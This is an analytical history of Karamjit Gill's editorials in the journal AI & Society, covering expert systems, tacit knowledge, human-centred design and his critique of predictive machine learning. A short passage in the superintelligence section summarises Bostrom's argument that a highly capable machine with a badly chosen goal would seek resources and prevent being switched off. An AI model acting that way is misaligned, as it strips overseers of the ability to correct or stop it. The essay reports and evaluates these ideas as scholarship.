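# Karamjit Gill's editorials and the editorial stance of AI & Society, 1987 to 2026

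## Origins in the expert-systems era, 1981 to 1998

*AI & Society* is an academic journal about artificial intelligence and its effects on work, culture and public life, published by Springer since the 1980s. Its founding editor is Karamjit S. Gill, a computer scientist and now professor emeritus at the University of Brighton. He has written several dozen editorials, essays and book reviews for the journal, going by his page on dblp, a database of computer-science publications.

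A journal editorial is a short piece, usually at the front of an issue, in which the editor introduces the articles and says what the field should worry about. Contributors don't endorse it, so it is good evidence of the editor's views but weak evidence of theirs.

Gill's editorials repeatedly argue that technology should combine machine calculation with human judgment instead of replacing judgment with calculation. He calls this combination human-machine symbiosis. He built the argument in the 1980s against a different kind of AI, taking most of its parts from other people, and has since applied it to the internet, deep learning and chatbots.

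### How the journal began

Gill traces the journal's outlook to the Lucas Plan of 1976. Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer with many military contracts, was cutting jobs, and in response its shop stewards proposed socially useful products that the same workforce could make instead. In *Architect or Bee?*, Gill (2016) calls Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist at Lucas, the plan's architect. That editorial, a tribute to Cooley as he stepped down as chair of the journal's board, is Gill's fullest account of the founding. Gill's *Transformative engagement* (2016) adds some details that it omits.

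Gill came to the field through education. In 1981 he started the Computer-Aided Animated Arts Theatre in Brighton, which combined art, speech, robotics and performance to design interactive tools for children with learning difficulties. That summer he came across Cooley's book, also titled *Architect or Bee?*, at a summer school in Sussex. The theatre project led to a research centre, which held a conference in Brighton in 1983 on "Artificial Intelligence for Society". The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett chaired the conference, where someone suggested a humanistic forum on AI as an alternative to the view of thinking as computation.

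Gill then spent a sabbatical year, 1985–86, at the Greater London Enterprise Board, which London's Labour council had created to support local industry. Cooley worked there, setting up "Technology Networks" that linked universities with trade unions and community groups. He sponsored Gill's research trip to the United States and introduced him to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist, who put him in touch with Marvin Minsky, Hubert Dreyfus and Terry Winograd, among others. The idea of a journal, which Gill wanted to call *Knowledge and Society*, took shape during a seminar he gave at the MIT Media Lab. Weizenbaum and Minsky both backed the journal, even though Minsky was one of the most committed advocates of machine intelligence.

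Back in London, Gill put the proposal to several publishers, and Springer responded. Jamie Cameron, who had been at Wiley when it published the papers of the 1983 conference, was now opening Springer's London office. He suggested the name *AI & Society*. In *Transformative engagement*, Gill connects the name with a decade in which AI's "high priests" exaggerated and politicians claimed there was no such thing as society. Margaret Thatcher's remark to that effect was published in the autumn of 1987, after the first issue, so the name seems to have acquired this meaning later.

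The launch date is also unclear. Both editorials put it in July 1986, but they also describe a 1987 event at a meeting of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American group. One calls this event the North American inauguration and the other calls it the launch. The printed record favours 1987. A library's entry for *AI & society* has print beginning with the July–September 1987 issue, and Richard Ennals's *Socially useful artificial intelligence* (1987), from that issue, is dated July. July 1986 is probably when the founders and Springer reached agreement. Gill's two accounts also differ on whether the journal began with human-centred systems and moved to machine intelligence or the reverse. He was recalling events from thirty years earlier, and his accounts are more reliable about people than about dates.

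### Expert systems and the bottleneck

The founders were worried about a kind of AI called the expert system. It consisted mainly of a store of if-then rules about some subject and a general program that applied them to the facts of a case. A medical rule might be "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, then consider meningitis." A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the system on test cases and took its mistakes back to the specialist for another round. A training-course outline printed in Computers and People (1987) lists "knowledge acquisition" first under knowledge engineering, ahead of the programming.

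Collecting rules from specialists took far longer than applying them by computer, and specialists often could not explain how they had reached a decision. Engineers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Satinder Gill (2023), in *Why thinking about the tacit is key for shaping our AI futures*, objects to the word "bottleneck". She thinks engineers should have valued the tacit knowledge they treated as a blockage. Tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is knowledge that people show in skilled action and judgement but cannot fully put into words or rules.

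Suppose a knowledge engineer asks a toolroom turner, who cuts precise metal parts on a lathe, when to slow the tool down. The turner says, "When it starts to sound rough," and the engineer writes that down as a rule. But applying the rule still takes the turner's judgement, because what counts as rough depends on the metal, the wear on the tool and how firmly the part is held. The engineer can add a microphone and a threshold, then a threshold for each alloy, a correction for worn tools, and a rule for which rule wins when two conflict. Each addition is feasible, but no number of them would match the turner's ability to cope with a part that nobody anticipated.

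In *Human Centred Systems*, an article for the first issue, Cooley (1987) took up the industrial version of this problem. Manufacturers had been replacing skilled turning with numerically controlled machines, whose programmers had to describe the tool's path in a limited set of symbolic commands for points, lines and surfaces. Cooley preferred "analogic part programming", the subject of a 1975 MIT thesis by David Gossard. The machinist watches a display of the workpiece and the cutter, and makes the cut on screen with a joystick or crank. The system derives the tool's motion from these hand movements, so nobody has to describe it in symbols.

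This is a good answer to the bottleneck, but it implies that the turner's inability to state the rules does not by itself keep the skill out of machines. If a machine can record a skilled movement directly from the hand, that inability only prevents the skill from being captured through interviews. Cooley could concede this in 1987 without much damage to his argument, because a recording of one cut contains no judgement about the next part. Deep learning, which works from large numbers of examples, would make the concession much more damaging.

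Josefson, in *The Nurse As An Engineer*, asked similar questions about nursing, for which developers were already working on expert systems. In one model of the job, quoted in Hodges' Model's *'Nurse as Engineer' by Josefson* (2025), the nurse collects data, reaches a diagnosis, sets objectives and selects from a known repertoire of interventions, which is close to a specification for an expert system. In another model, each patient is just as individual, but the nurse's search for the right response cannot be analysed because it takes more judgement and intuition. Choosing between these models also means deciding, to a large extent, what a computer can do on a ward.

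The expert-systems industry was in retreat by the end of the 1980s. Fox (1992), in *Methodologies for knowledge engineering*, recalls that the technology was up and coming early in the decade but had lost credibility and was no longer a priority for companies by the late eighties. Human-centred writers could fairly feel that events had gone their way, but the decline did not show that Polanyi was right. Fox describes a cycle of inflated expectations and disappointment, and a market can collapse for other reasons, such as the cost of keeping thousands of rules up to date.

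### Four sources for one argument

Gill's most repeated formula, "from judgement to calculation", is the subtitle of Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords and turning the user's sentences back into questions. He was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA and today's chatbots, traces the contrast in the subtitle to Hannah Arendt, who wrote of government policymakers that they "did not judge; they calculated". The contrast is aimed at instrumental reason, the practice of working out the most efficient means to an end without examining the end.

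Weizenbaum argued that people ought not to hand court rulings or psychiatric assessments to computers, though he allowed that computers might reach correct decisions in some cases. He objected that their decisions would rest on a basis that no human being should accept, and that nobody would be responsible for them any longer.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart argued that novices follow explicit rules, while experts mostly respond to a situation by recognizing it as similar to others they have handled. On their account, an interviewer who demands rules gets the beginner's version of the subject, even from an expert, and a system built on those rules will perform worse than the expert it imitates. Dreyfus returned to the theme in the journal in 1988 with *The Socratic and Platonic Basis of Cognitivism* (listed in dblp's *AI & Society,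 Volume 2, 1988*).

Gill's slogan "Machines calculate, humans make judgements", the opening line of *Transformative engagement*, conflates these two arguments. It can be read as a description or a prohibition. If a computer turned out to make excellent clinical judgements, this would undermine Dreyfus's argument but not Weizenbaum's, or at least not in the same way, because Weizenbaum would still ask who is responsible for the decision.

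Cooley supplied the political argument. Frederick Winslow Taylor's "scientific management" had separated thinking from doing in factories by having managers plan each job and instruct workers in minute detail. Cooley argued that computers were bringing the same separation into offices. One of his examples, HARNESS, was a software package that limited architects to arranging pre-set building elements. Architects at a local authority reported that colleagues who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find normal design work because employers thought they had lost their skills. Cooley also cites experiments in which an engineer's design efficiency at a screen fell by 30–40% in the first hour and 70–80% in the second. Those figures come from a 1973 conference paper and the story about the architects is second-hand, so neither is much evidence of how common the damage was. The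 title of Cooley's book comes from Marx, who observed that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, builds the structure in imagination first.

Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, built design software that displayed a control system's stability, speed of response and sensitivity to disturbances, and left the designer to judge whether the result was good enough. He saw the alternative as codifying what designers know into a sequence of simple choices that someone with less training could make.

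Rosenbrock later defended this philosophically in *Machines with a Purpose* (1990). Physics usually explains motion by causes, as when a force F acts on a mass m and produces an acceleration a, with F = ma. But the same motion follows from a principle about the whole path. The "action", S = ∫ L dt, is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, L, added up over time. The body follows the path for which S is stationary, meaning that small changes to the path leave S unchanged to first order. Described that way, the motion looks as if it were directed towards an end. The two descriptions make the same predictions, so Rosenbrock held that treating the world purely as causal mechanism is a choice, and that engineers may just as well begin from purposes. The mathematics is sound, but it is much more doubtful that a principle about the paths of particles lends any support to claims about human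 purposes, and the case for his design software doesn't need that support.

Symbiosis follows fairly directly from this. If skilled people know more than they can state, a system that runs only on stated rules will waste what they know and, over time, erode it. Computers, however, are much better at calculation, so designers should leave judgement to the worker and supply calculation in a form the worker can steer. Cooley describes a medical system of this kind then being developed at the Enterprise Board. Its core of rules holds the facts of the field, while tacit knowledge, intuition and imagination stay outside that core. It shows doctor and patient a range of treatments to discuss instead of a single best answer.

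Taken literally, the slogan "machines calculate, humans make judgements" describes the division of work that Cooley rejected. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider had written of "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960, and Cooley thought the early version of that idea repeated Taylorism by sorting work into creative and non-creative parts, then giving the first to the human and the second to the machine. He argued that real designers move back and forth between numbers and judgement in an order that nobody can fix in advance. Gill puts it better in *Architect or Bee?*, where he writes of an "interplay" between human skill and the machine's capacity to calculate, and the slogan is more charitably read in that sense.

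Cooley used the same examples to argue against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt to it. Engineers could program a lathe through symbols or through a joystick, so the hardware did not determine which method companies chose. He concluded that large corporations' lack of enthusiasm for the joystick was a political judgement and had nothing to do with the technology. However, he gives no figures on cost or output, so it is hard to rule out that symbolic programming was more profitable. A more serious test was just starting in 1987, with objectives but no results yet. Nine partners in three European countries had £3.8 million over three years to design what they hoped would be the first human-centred computer-integrated manufacturing system.

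Two of Gill's later phrases extend Weizenbaum's worry. "Faustian bargain" describes giving up human autonomy in return for the services machines provide. "Prediction paradigm", from 2020, is his name for using machine learning to forecast, and then steer, what people do.

### Gill's early texts and the missing editorials

Gill published much less in these years than he did later. dblp lists *Reflections on Participatory Design* (1989), an eighteen-page article in the journal. Participatory design, a practice especially strong in Scandinavia, involves the people who will use a system in designing it. The argument about tacit knowledge leads to this practice, because workers who can't convey their knowledge in an interview have to take part in the design. Gill's two main statements date from 1996. *The Human-Centred Movement: The British Context* appeared in the journal. *The Foundations of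 Human-centred Systems* takes up the first 68 pages of *Human Machine Symbiosis*, a book he edited, and by then symbiosis had evidently become the name for the whole programme. The same book has a chapter by Satinder Gill devoted to Rosenbrock's ideas, as dblp's *Satinder P. Gill* page shows.

A posting to the Humanist discussion list, *9.657 human-centred design*, records Gill's definition, from this period, of the human-centred approach as a technological tradition that "places human need, skill, creativity and potentiality at the centre". The writer adds that the approach began in Britain in the late 1970s and that its goals included systems at least as economical as conventional ones. This economic goal makes human-centredness a claim about performance, which could prove false, as well as a moral preference.

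Satinder Gill's *On two AI traditions* (1988) treated the British approach to knowledge-based systems as predominantly rationalistic and contrasted it with a Scandinavian one. Human-centred writers in Britain were a minority arguing with their colleagues, and they had close allies in Sweden on the subject of tacit knowledge.

It is harder to establish who signed the first editorials. The only one from 1987 to 1989 with an identifiable signature is *Editorial* by Negrotti (1988), who introduced that year's second issue as guest editor. The Knowledge Engineering Review's *From the journals* lists that piece in the issue's contents, but dblp omits it and starts the issue with Dreyfus. dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 3, 1989* shows no editorials for 1989 either. An *Editorial* (1992) has no named author, though it cites Gill's 1986 conference volume. The earliest editorial that dblp credits to Gill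 dates from 1999. Because dblp has known omissions, he may well have written others before then, but his editorial voice in the first twelve years has to be reconstructed partly from signed articles and partly from his later recollections.

The early journal's contents pages show more variety than those memories suggest. dblp lists a 1988 article by Karl Wiig giving a "commercial perspective" on knowledge-based systems, published a few months before Rosenbrock's on engineering as an art. *Guest editorial* (Clark and Lutz, 1990) cites the original work on back-propagation, the method that now trains most neural networks, and NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud from examples rather than from rules gathered by interviewing experts.

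## The internet years, 1999 to 2015

In *Transformative engagement*, published online in September 2015 and in print in 2016, Gill divides the journal's history into three phases: machine intelligence in the 1980s, human-centred systems in the 1990s, and knowledge, culture and communication since then. His 2016 tribute to Cooley reverses the order of the first two.

The journal probably covered both human-centred systems and machine intelligence from the beginning, and European research programmes then shifted the balance. Gill cites its old subtitle, "Journal of human-centred systems and machine intelligence", in *Knowledge Networking in Cross Cultural Settings*, a symposium paper from 2000 or later, and in *Rethinking the Interaction Architecture*, a book chapter from 2008. The early contents pages also mix the two subjects, so it is unclear from either the subtitle or the contents which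 came first. Gill also writes that in the 1990s the journal's focus "reflected back" on human-centred systems, which sounds like a return to an earlier interest.

Gill's editorials are scarce for much of this period. dblp lists one from 1999, none from 2000 to 2006, and four from 2013. The best evidence of his thinking around 2000 is therefore a signed article, as it was for the 1980s.

### Culture and the research networks

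The turn to culture grew out of European Union research networks. One linked European and Japanese researchers working on human-centred systems and globalisation. A later one, the EU–India Cross-Cultural Innovation Network, joined five European institutions, including Brighton and Aachen, to four Indian ones in Delhi, Gujarat and Punjab. Its members wanted to connect universities with entrepreneurs and learn which ways of organising innovation would work in another region.

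In *Knowledge Networking in Cross-Cultural Settings*, Gill (2002) uses the EU–India network as his main example. He proposes a symbiosis between local and global knowledge. He had earlier proposed this pairing for a worker and a machine, and here he applies it to whole regions. He calls the aim "valorisation of diversity", meaning that a shared network should build on what local bodies of knowledge have in common while preserving their differences.

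In the symposium paper, Gill argues that technology is a technical product that engineers can hand over in a fairly linear way with explicit instructions. But people produce knowledge socially and part of it is tacit, so someone who receives only the explicit part may not be able to make sense of it. He concludes that knowledge "cannot be codified and explicated as if it were data". He adds that even public, codified knowledge depends on lectures, seminars and workshops to spread. This is the argument about the turner and the lathe on a larger scale, except that a whole social setting gets lost between regions.

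Gill does not define culture formally, but he uses the word to mean roughly the shared experience, language, relationships and outlook that let people make sense of a piece of knowledge. He does not idealise culture. He writes that tacit knowledge is not in itself homogeneous or democratic, and that it reflects the power struggles of the society that holds it.

At workshops in Brighton in September 1999, members of the network said that "systems" models of innovation might transfer between regions but that "cultural" models might not. Their example of a cultural model was SEWA, an organisation of self-employed women that began in Gujarat. They said it might not work elsewhere unless somebody recreated its cultural context there.

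This claim can be tested, and to a fair extent it was false. SEWA already had sister organisations in other Indian states by then. Amul, a Gujarati dairy cooperative that the network also planned to study, had been the model for a national programme of village dairy cooperatives since 1970. Cultural models can therefore spread, at least within one country. Gill was right, however, that they needed organisers in each place to establish them.

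His statement about data is too strong, and the symposium paper contains counterexamples. Gill quotes with approval Vikas Nath, who wrote for an Indian sustainable-development network. Nath's examples include two transfers of data. Information about the nutritional value of grains can improve the health of people with little to spend on food, and public disclosure of industrial pollution can lead to a cleaner environment. Gill also prints comments from Anita Anand of the Women Media Centre in Delhi, who asks whether someone could create a system to collect, preserve and share what marginalised people know about seeds, soil and textiles. This knowledge often dies with its holders, and preserving it in such a system would require recording a good deal of it.

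The network planned a database, a website and electronic newsletters. In one offshoot, computer networking lecturers at Brighton and Delhi had their students produce web tutorials. The lecturers also planned an online forum where the students' exchanges would build up a shared knowledge base. These efforts fit a weaker version of Gill's claim, that records hold some knowledge and people have to supply the rest.

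### The citizen and the "human window"

In the 1980s the knowledge at risk was that of experts at work, but by about 2000 it could be that of anyone who dealt with an institution. In the symposium paper, Gill argues that technologies used to outlast the people who adopted them but now change several times within one life, so societies have no time to absorb them. Institutions were also replacing the human intermediaries who had helped people take part with an "electronic mediating system" whose rules were fixed in advance. People who could not influence such a system would tend to withdraw from it, and Gill thought this "forced" self-exclusion would weaken the institutions further.

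He then tried to turn this complaint into a theory of interfaces, based on a distinction between "reality", the world as people observe and measure it, and "actuality", the world as they experience it. The terms may have come through his Japanese contacts, since he cites a 2003 book on actuality by Kenichi Uchiyama, a business researcher in Tokyo. A "symbiotic interface" would bridge the two by letting users from different backgrounds pool their knowledge while keeping their cultural differences. In a 2007 article, Gill complained that interfaces for health care, work and education still consisted mainly of skills training, mechanical feedback and "objectified" evaluation.

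That article appeared in AI & Society's *Birthday issue volume 21.4* (2007). Gill's editorial for the issue used Weizenbaum's phrase "from judgement to calculation" in its title, and Cooley used the same title for an article in the issue, according to the contents list McCarty (2007) posted in *new publication*. Gill shared his attachment to the phrase with the journal's founding circle, and he returned to it in a 2010 editorial titled *Ethics of calculation*.

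In *The Internet of things! then what?*, Gill (2013) presents data as the human-centred movement's next concern, after workers' skill and experts' knowledge. Companies were promising to connect appliances, cars, clothing and bodies to the internet, where algorithms would monitor and direct people. He adds that he had raised the "data-driven society" in his editorials for two earlier issues that year.

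In this piece Gill mainly criticises "algorithmic regulation", an idea of the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Its supporters hoped that governments could base decisions on what we know instead of what we think. Gill answers that what we know is only reality as somebody has observed it, including the observer's prejudices, and that it differs from what we ought to know. A government that ignores what people think also loses a way to discover what it failed to measure. If a council schedules home-care visits using records of past requests, for example, it will keep neglecting people who needed help but never asked, and more such records won't correct the mistake.

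This argument is better than the one about tacit knowledge in at least one respect. It would hold even if a machine could learn everything the turner knows, because people would still have to decide what to measure and what to aim for.

Other claims in the editorial are weaker. Gill suggests that the Fukushima nuclear accident and the financial crisis were arguably products of an "algorithmic culture". The claim has some merit for the financial crisis, since banks had relied heavily on mathematical models of risk. But a Japanese parliamentary commission had concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, which was a failure of human judgement. Gill also expects the Internet of Things to monitor people's thoughts, without explaining how. His discussion of Riot, surveillance software that mined social-networking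 sites to track people's movements and predict their behaviour, is stronger. Seven years later, this kind of prediction became his main subject.

Gill's most practical proposal is that designers of online public services should leave some "human windows" open, by which he means people who can interpret a case and respond to it. Governments were moving health, education, welfare and employment services online as if these were forms of data management, and he feared that this would close such windows. He wants some kept open because nobody can anticipate every failure of a complex system. An auditor could check this fairly easily, for example by finding out whether a claimant can reach a person with the authority to change a decision. The proposal also gives the slogan about machines and judgement a definite meaning, which it often lacks elsewhere in his writing.

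Contributors did not always share his alarm. In a short editorial on cyberspace in 2012, Gill introduced an article in which the contributor argued that "cognitive machines" extend people's rationality and reduce dysfunctional conflict in organisations. Gill evidently considered this a loss, commenting that in the human-centred tradition one could see it as a change "from wisdom to calculation and then to being a cognitive machine".

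Springer Professional's *Issue 1/2013* (2013) lists the articles in the first issue of the 2013 anniversary volume under the heading "A Faustian Exchange", but the shared heading does not show that the contributors thought they were describing a Faustian bargain. Gill also gave a friendly summary of the "New Mind", Riccardo Manzotti and Robert Pepperell's theory that the mind extends beyond the brain into the body and the world. The journal then printed an objection by Andreas Elpidorou, directly followed by Manzotti and Pepperell's reply, as dblp's *AI & Society, Volume 28* (2013) shows. Elpidorou objected that the theory does not specify which aspect of the mind extends.

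### Relational interaction

By 2015 Gill had rewritten some lines by T. S. Eliot that he had quoted two years earlier. Where Eliot asked about the wisdom lost in knowledge, Gill opens *Transformative engagement* by asking about wisdom lost in algorithms and judgement lost in calculation. Near the end, he makes a more original claim, that research on interactive technology is shifting from "transactional" to "relational" interaction. He connects this shift with work on collective intelligence, social networking, crowdsourcing and software agents.

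He does not define "transactional" or "relational". Booking a doctor's appointment on a website is presumably transactional, since the patient and the system only exchange a few pieces of information. When the doctor and patient look at a scan together and work out what to do, each adjusts to the other's pauses, gestures and tone of voice. An interface that supports this would be relational.

Gill names three gaps in the research. Researchers don't know how to perceive the tacit dimension of the relation between people and technology (the theoretical gap), how to embed it in the design of an interface (the methodological gap), or how to "mediate" it when implementing the interface (the application gap). The line between the last two is unclear. He says *Tacit Engagement*, a 2015 book by Satinder Gill, provides a foundation for the theory and the method, which leaves the application gap open.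 She is his daughter, so his endorsement is not independent.

The editorial alone gives a designer nothing to build or test. Satinder Gill's research offers more. Her *Body moves and tacit knowing* (2004) treats an interface as a process of mediation that allows for tacit knowing. It starts from a breakdown in apprenticeship among people working at a distance, which had been put down to a lack of experience. One of its two cases concerns how people interpret colours in a landscape-architecture task, and the other concerns people sketching together on an electronic whiteboard.

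The sketching research is the closest thing to an experiment. Satinder Gill and her colleagues had identified "Body Moves", ways in which people coordinate their bodies as they work together. In one of these, the "parallel coordinated move", two people act at exactly the same time and in time with the voice of one of them, but they do different things, so neither is imitating the other. *Patterns of synchrony and rhythm* reports that the observed move lasted two seconds and compares it to musicians playing in unison.

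In a further study, pairs of Stanford undergraduates drew on a SmartBoard, an electronic whiteboard that only one person could touch at a time. This let the researchers see what happens to collaboration when people cannot draw simultaneously. *Introduction*, an article on "knowledge in co-action", adds that people using several SmartBoards showed similar patterns of alignment and parallel action, though in a very different form from those at an ordinary whiteboard.

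A designer could test whether simultaneous touch supports this kind of coordination. She could build one surface that accepts a single touch and another that accepts several, film pairs of people doing the same task on each, and count the parallel moves. If the counts didn't differ, the idea would be in doubt. She would also need to compare the finished drawings, because better coordination might not lead to better work.

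However, the test covers only part of what Karamjit Gill wanted. It measures a relation between two people who share a device, whereas the gaps he described are between people and technology. Satinder Gill's *Tacit Engagement* (2015) covers a wider range of systems, including robotics and knowledge management, and illustrates her methods with case studies. Its fifth chapter arrives at the concept of tacit engagement through eight projects in artistic and design research. Designers can learn from such projects what to look for, but the projects don't provide a standard for testing an interface.

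*Transformative engagement* also lists existential risk from AI among the journal's fundamental questions. Gill cites growing concern about a loss of human control over "computer-based intelligences" and refers to a 2008–09 study of long-term AI futures by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He devoted an editorial to superintelligence a year later. Others in the field had already raised the risk, including Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

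Gill says that the choices depend on whether people design "machines with purpose or machines for calculation", but he does not explain how control might be lost. He takes the contrast from Rosenbrock, who meant human purposes. Bostrom worried that a machine might pursue its own goal very competently, and calling for machines with purpose does not address that worry.

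## Deep learning, superintelligence and prediction, 2016 to 2022

By 2016 most of the excitement in AI was about deep learning, in which large networks of simple numerical units learn a task from examples. Several well-known scientists had also warned that machines might one day outthink people and escape their control. Gill (2016) discussed both subjects that February in *Artificial super intelligence*.

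### Superintelligence and the jet pilot

Gill starts with questions from a Cambridge symposium on white-collar jobs and adds others, such as whether a machine should ever turn off a life-support system. He also reports several views of catastrophic risk. He summarizes Bostrom as saying that self-improving AIs could enslave or destroy humanity "if they so wished". Bostrom doubts that anyone could control such machines, but thinks they would keep "human-friendly" values if people programmed the right ones into them.

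The phrase "if they so wished" leaves out the most important step in Bostrom's argument, which doesn't require the machine to wish anyone harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off, so a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would tend to seek both. A summary of Bostrom's book, listed in the references of Gill's later editorial *Uncommon voices of AI* (2017), gives a better illustration, which is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. This is true even though few humans bear them any ill will.

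Gill next cites Edward Geist, who worries more that AI will amplify human stupidity. It could make familiar weapons faster, cheaper and deadlier, and so upset the strategic balances that have kept the peace. Geist adds that a machine able to carry out elaborate plans without self-awareness could be more dangerous than a mechanical copy of a human mind. This last point is close to Bostrom's actual argument, though Gill doesn't mention the similarity.

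Gill reports a more practical suggestion from Seth Baum and Bruce Tonn. They say that campaigners should point to near-term benefits and build precautions into things people already do, because the usual ethical case for preventing catastrophes rests on benefits to the far future, which many people don't find motivating. Based on their survey of the threats, they think actions that appeal to "what people already care about" could address probably a large majority of the total.

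Gill does not choose between these views. He moves on to a TechCrunch column in which R. Boyd says the central issue of the century is the right balance between humans and automation, rather than machines taking over. When jets replaced propeller aircraft, Boyd writes, pilots had to learn what to hand to the automated systems and what to keep for themselves. The F-35 fighter's helmet goes further by connecting the pilot to sensors around the aircraft, so that the pilot can "see through" it. Some pilots describe the plane as an extension of themselves, and Boyd calls this a true symbiosis.

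The fighter pilot's helmet is a good example of symbiosis, since the pilot steers by what the machine supplies, but it is an odd choice for a movement inspired by the Lucas Plan. It also doesn't address Bostrom's question of what happens when a machine has plans of its own and people can't disengage it. A pilot can share work with an autopilot because neither is true of an autopilot.

"Racing to the precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, addresses the problem more directly in the same issue of the journal. It models teams competing to build the first advanced AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. Only a team far ahead can be careful without risking its lead. Gill reports that the danger grows when risk-taking matters more than skill, and when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The second result is surprising because people usually expect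 openness to make a race safer.

Gill also repeats a claim, which he attributes to the journalist Will Knight, that artificial neural networks cannot match the speed or accuracy of the brain. The claim was wrong about speed even then. A biological neuron typically fires at most a few hundred times a second, while the chips that ran neural networks performed trillions of operations a second. The brain's advantages were that it used little energy and learned from few examples. As for accuracy, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, a month after the editorial appeared. *The AI debate must stay grounded in reality* (2017), a sponsored article in Prospect, reported that AI was starting to outperform people in image and speech recognition.

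### The prediction paradigm

Gill's most substantial editorial of these years, *Prediction paradigm* (Gill, 2020), was published in August 2020 and is about machines that already existed. In it, he objects to using machine learning to forecast people's behaviour and then steer it. His examples become steadily more intimate, from policing to hiring to the body.

Gill begins with crime prediction, drawing on a review by the Coalition for Critical Technology, a group of researchers who oppose the practice. Programs trained on criminal-justice records inherit any prejudice in those records. Their predictions influence what the police do next, which produces new records that go back into the system.

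Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other because they patrolled the first more heavily. If a program then assigns 60% of patrols to the first district, police will, other things being equal, record offences in the same 60:40 ratio next year, and the program's prediction will look correct. If police instead send nearly all patrols to whichever district ranks higher, the gap in recorded crime will grow. Testing the program against the records won't reveal the mistake, because the records reflect the same uneven patrols. This is why the review, as Gill reports it, holds that technical criteria alone cannot establish whether such a system is safe to use.

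Gill cites the journalist Corinne Purtill's point that a hiring tool that ranks applicants will copy sexism in its data, faster and on a larger scale than any manager could. Purtill also found that such tools can identify decisions that make a workplace more diverse. One company, Humu, analysed staff surveys and turnover, then used a "nudge engine" to email employees suggestions for small changes in their behaviour. Gill is uneasy about this too. He says the purpose of predicting behaviour matters more than the tools, so steering people towards equality still needs a justification.

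Gill's discussion of Covid-19 relies on the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who imagined a government requiring every citizen to wear a bracelet that measured temperature and heart rate all day. Algorithms could detect an illness before the wearer noticed it, and might stop an epidemic within days. But because anger, boredom and love are also biological events, the same bracelet could record how someone reacts to a politician's speech. Harari feared that success against the virus would make this kind of surveillance legitimate. He preferred that citizens use such data to make their own choices and hold governments to account.

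Gill then says that prediction could neither foresee the pandemic nor provide "any relief or diagnosis" to patients. This claim was too sweeping, though he was right to be sceptical of the diagnostic programs available. In 2021, Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers on machine learning for chest scans of Covid patients and found that none of the models was fit for clinical use.

Gill relies on Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) for the business side. Companies collect more information about their users than they need to run a service. Zuboff calls the excess "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Predictions are worth more when they come true, so companies have a reason to influence behaviour too. Zuboff says they aim to "automate us". Gill adds emotion recognition, which extends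 the method from what people do to what they feel.

Gill disputes one of Zuboff's claims, that people had no experience by which to judge this threat. He answers that Weizenbaum, Dreyfus, Cooley and his own journal had been warning of it since the 1970s and 1980s. But Zuboff was right about the business model. The earlier warnings were about calculation replacing judgement at work and in institutions, and none of them was about a business that gives away services to sell forecasts of its users' behaviour. Gill himself concedes that the AI community did not foresee how fast companies would move or why.

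This leads Gill to revise his old formula. He described the challenge of the 1980s as "judgment to calculation", and he describes that of the 2020s as "Human to Calculation". He means that machines used to take over people's decisions, whereas now they turn people themselves into data. In the old problem, for example, a scoring program replaces a loan officer. In the new one, a system collects an applicant's movements, purchases and tone of voice, and also chooses which offers to show her. The phrase describes a real change, although Gill overstates it when he says that it excludes "the human itself".

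### Viruses, tsunamis and inevitability

Gill opposes technological determinism throughout the editorial. He complains that companies sell prediction "under the cloak of inevitability", and writes that the prediction paradigm spread from universities to Silicon Valley like a virus and then through the world "like a tsunami". He ends with Cooley's remark that the future is not "out there" like an undiscovered coastline, because people have yet to build it.

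These images conflict with the argument. No one causes a tsunami, and people can only get out of its way. The virus fits somewhat better, since Gill uses it to say that prediction, like Covid, needs human intervention to control it. But a virus has no customers or investors, so the comparison hides the people whom the rest of the editorial tries to hold responsible.

It also leads him into a mistake about universities. He suggests that ethical limits might have contained prediction at MIT and Stanford, but that those limits disappeared when it reached Silicon Valley. Yet a few pages earlier he had described a problem that began inside a university, when MIT apologised for a large image collection whose labels included racist and misogynistic terms. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane, whose criticism he cites, found that researchers had gathered pictures of people without consent or ethical scrutiny.

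Gill's historical account is a better argument against determinism than his metaphors are. Following Zuboff, he says that individuals wanted services quickly, public institutions could not supply them, and technology companies filled the gap for profit. Better-funded public services might have left a smaller gap. Governments could also refuse a technology that worked, as San Francisco did in 2019 when it barred its police from using facial recognition.

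Still, determinists have a point that Gill doesn't fully address, and two articles he summarises help explain it. In the 2020 issue, Nello Cristianini and Teresa Scantamburlo consider systems that score and regulate people. Each new member makes it harder for everyone else to stay out, until the system reaches a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone. They ask whether a business without the internet has any real choice about joining it. The race between AI developers has a similar structure, because a team that slows down by itself may lose.

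In both cases, the outcome can look inevitable to each participant even though they could change it together, through a law or an agreement. Determinism is therefore wrong as a general theory, but it fairly describes what happens when nobody coordinates. Gill appeals to scientists and engineers to be "architects" of the future, but this remedy is too individual for a problem of coordination.

### The objection to value alignment

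"Alignment" is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. In *Prediction paradigm*, Gill objects that morals have evolved over centuries as learnt behaviour and cannot simply be translated into logical rules. He raises this objection while reporting the views of the computer scientist Luís Moniz Pereira, who is less pessimistic and thinks that intelligent machines may one day live alongside people and learn moral norms from experience.

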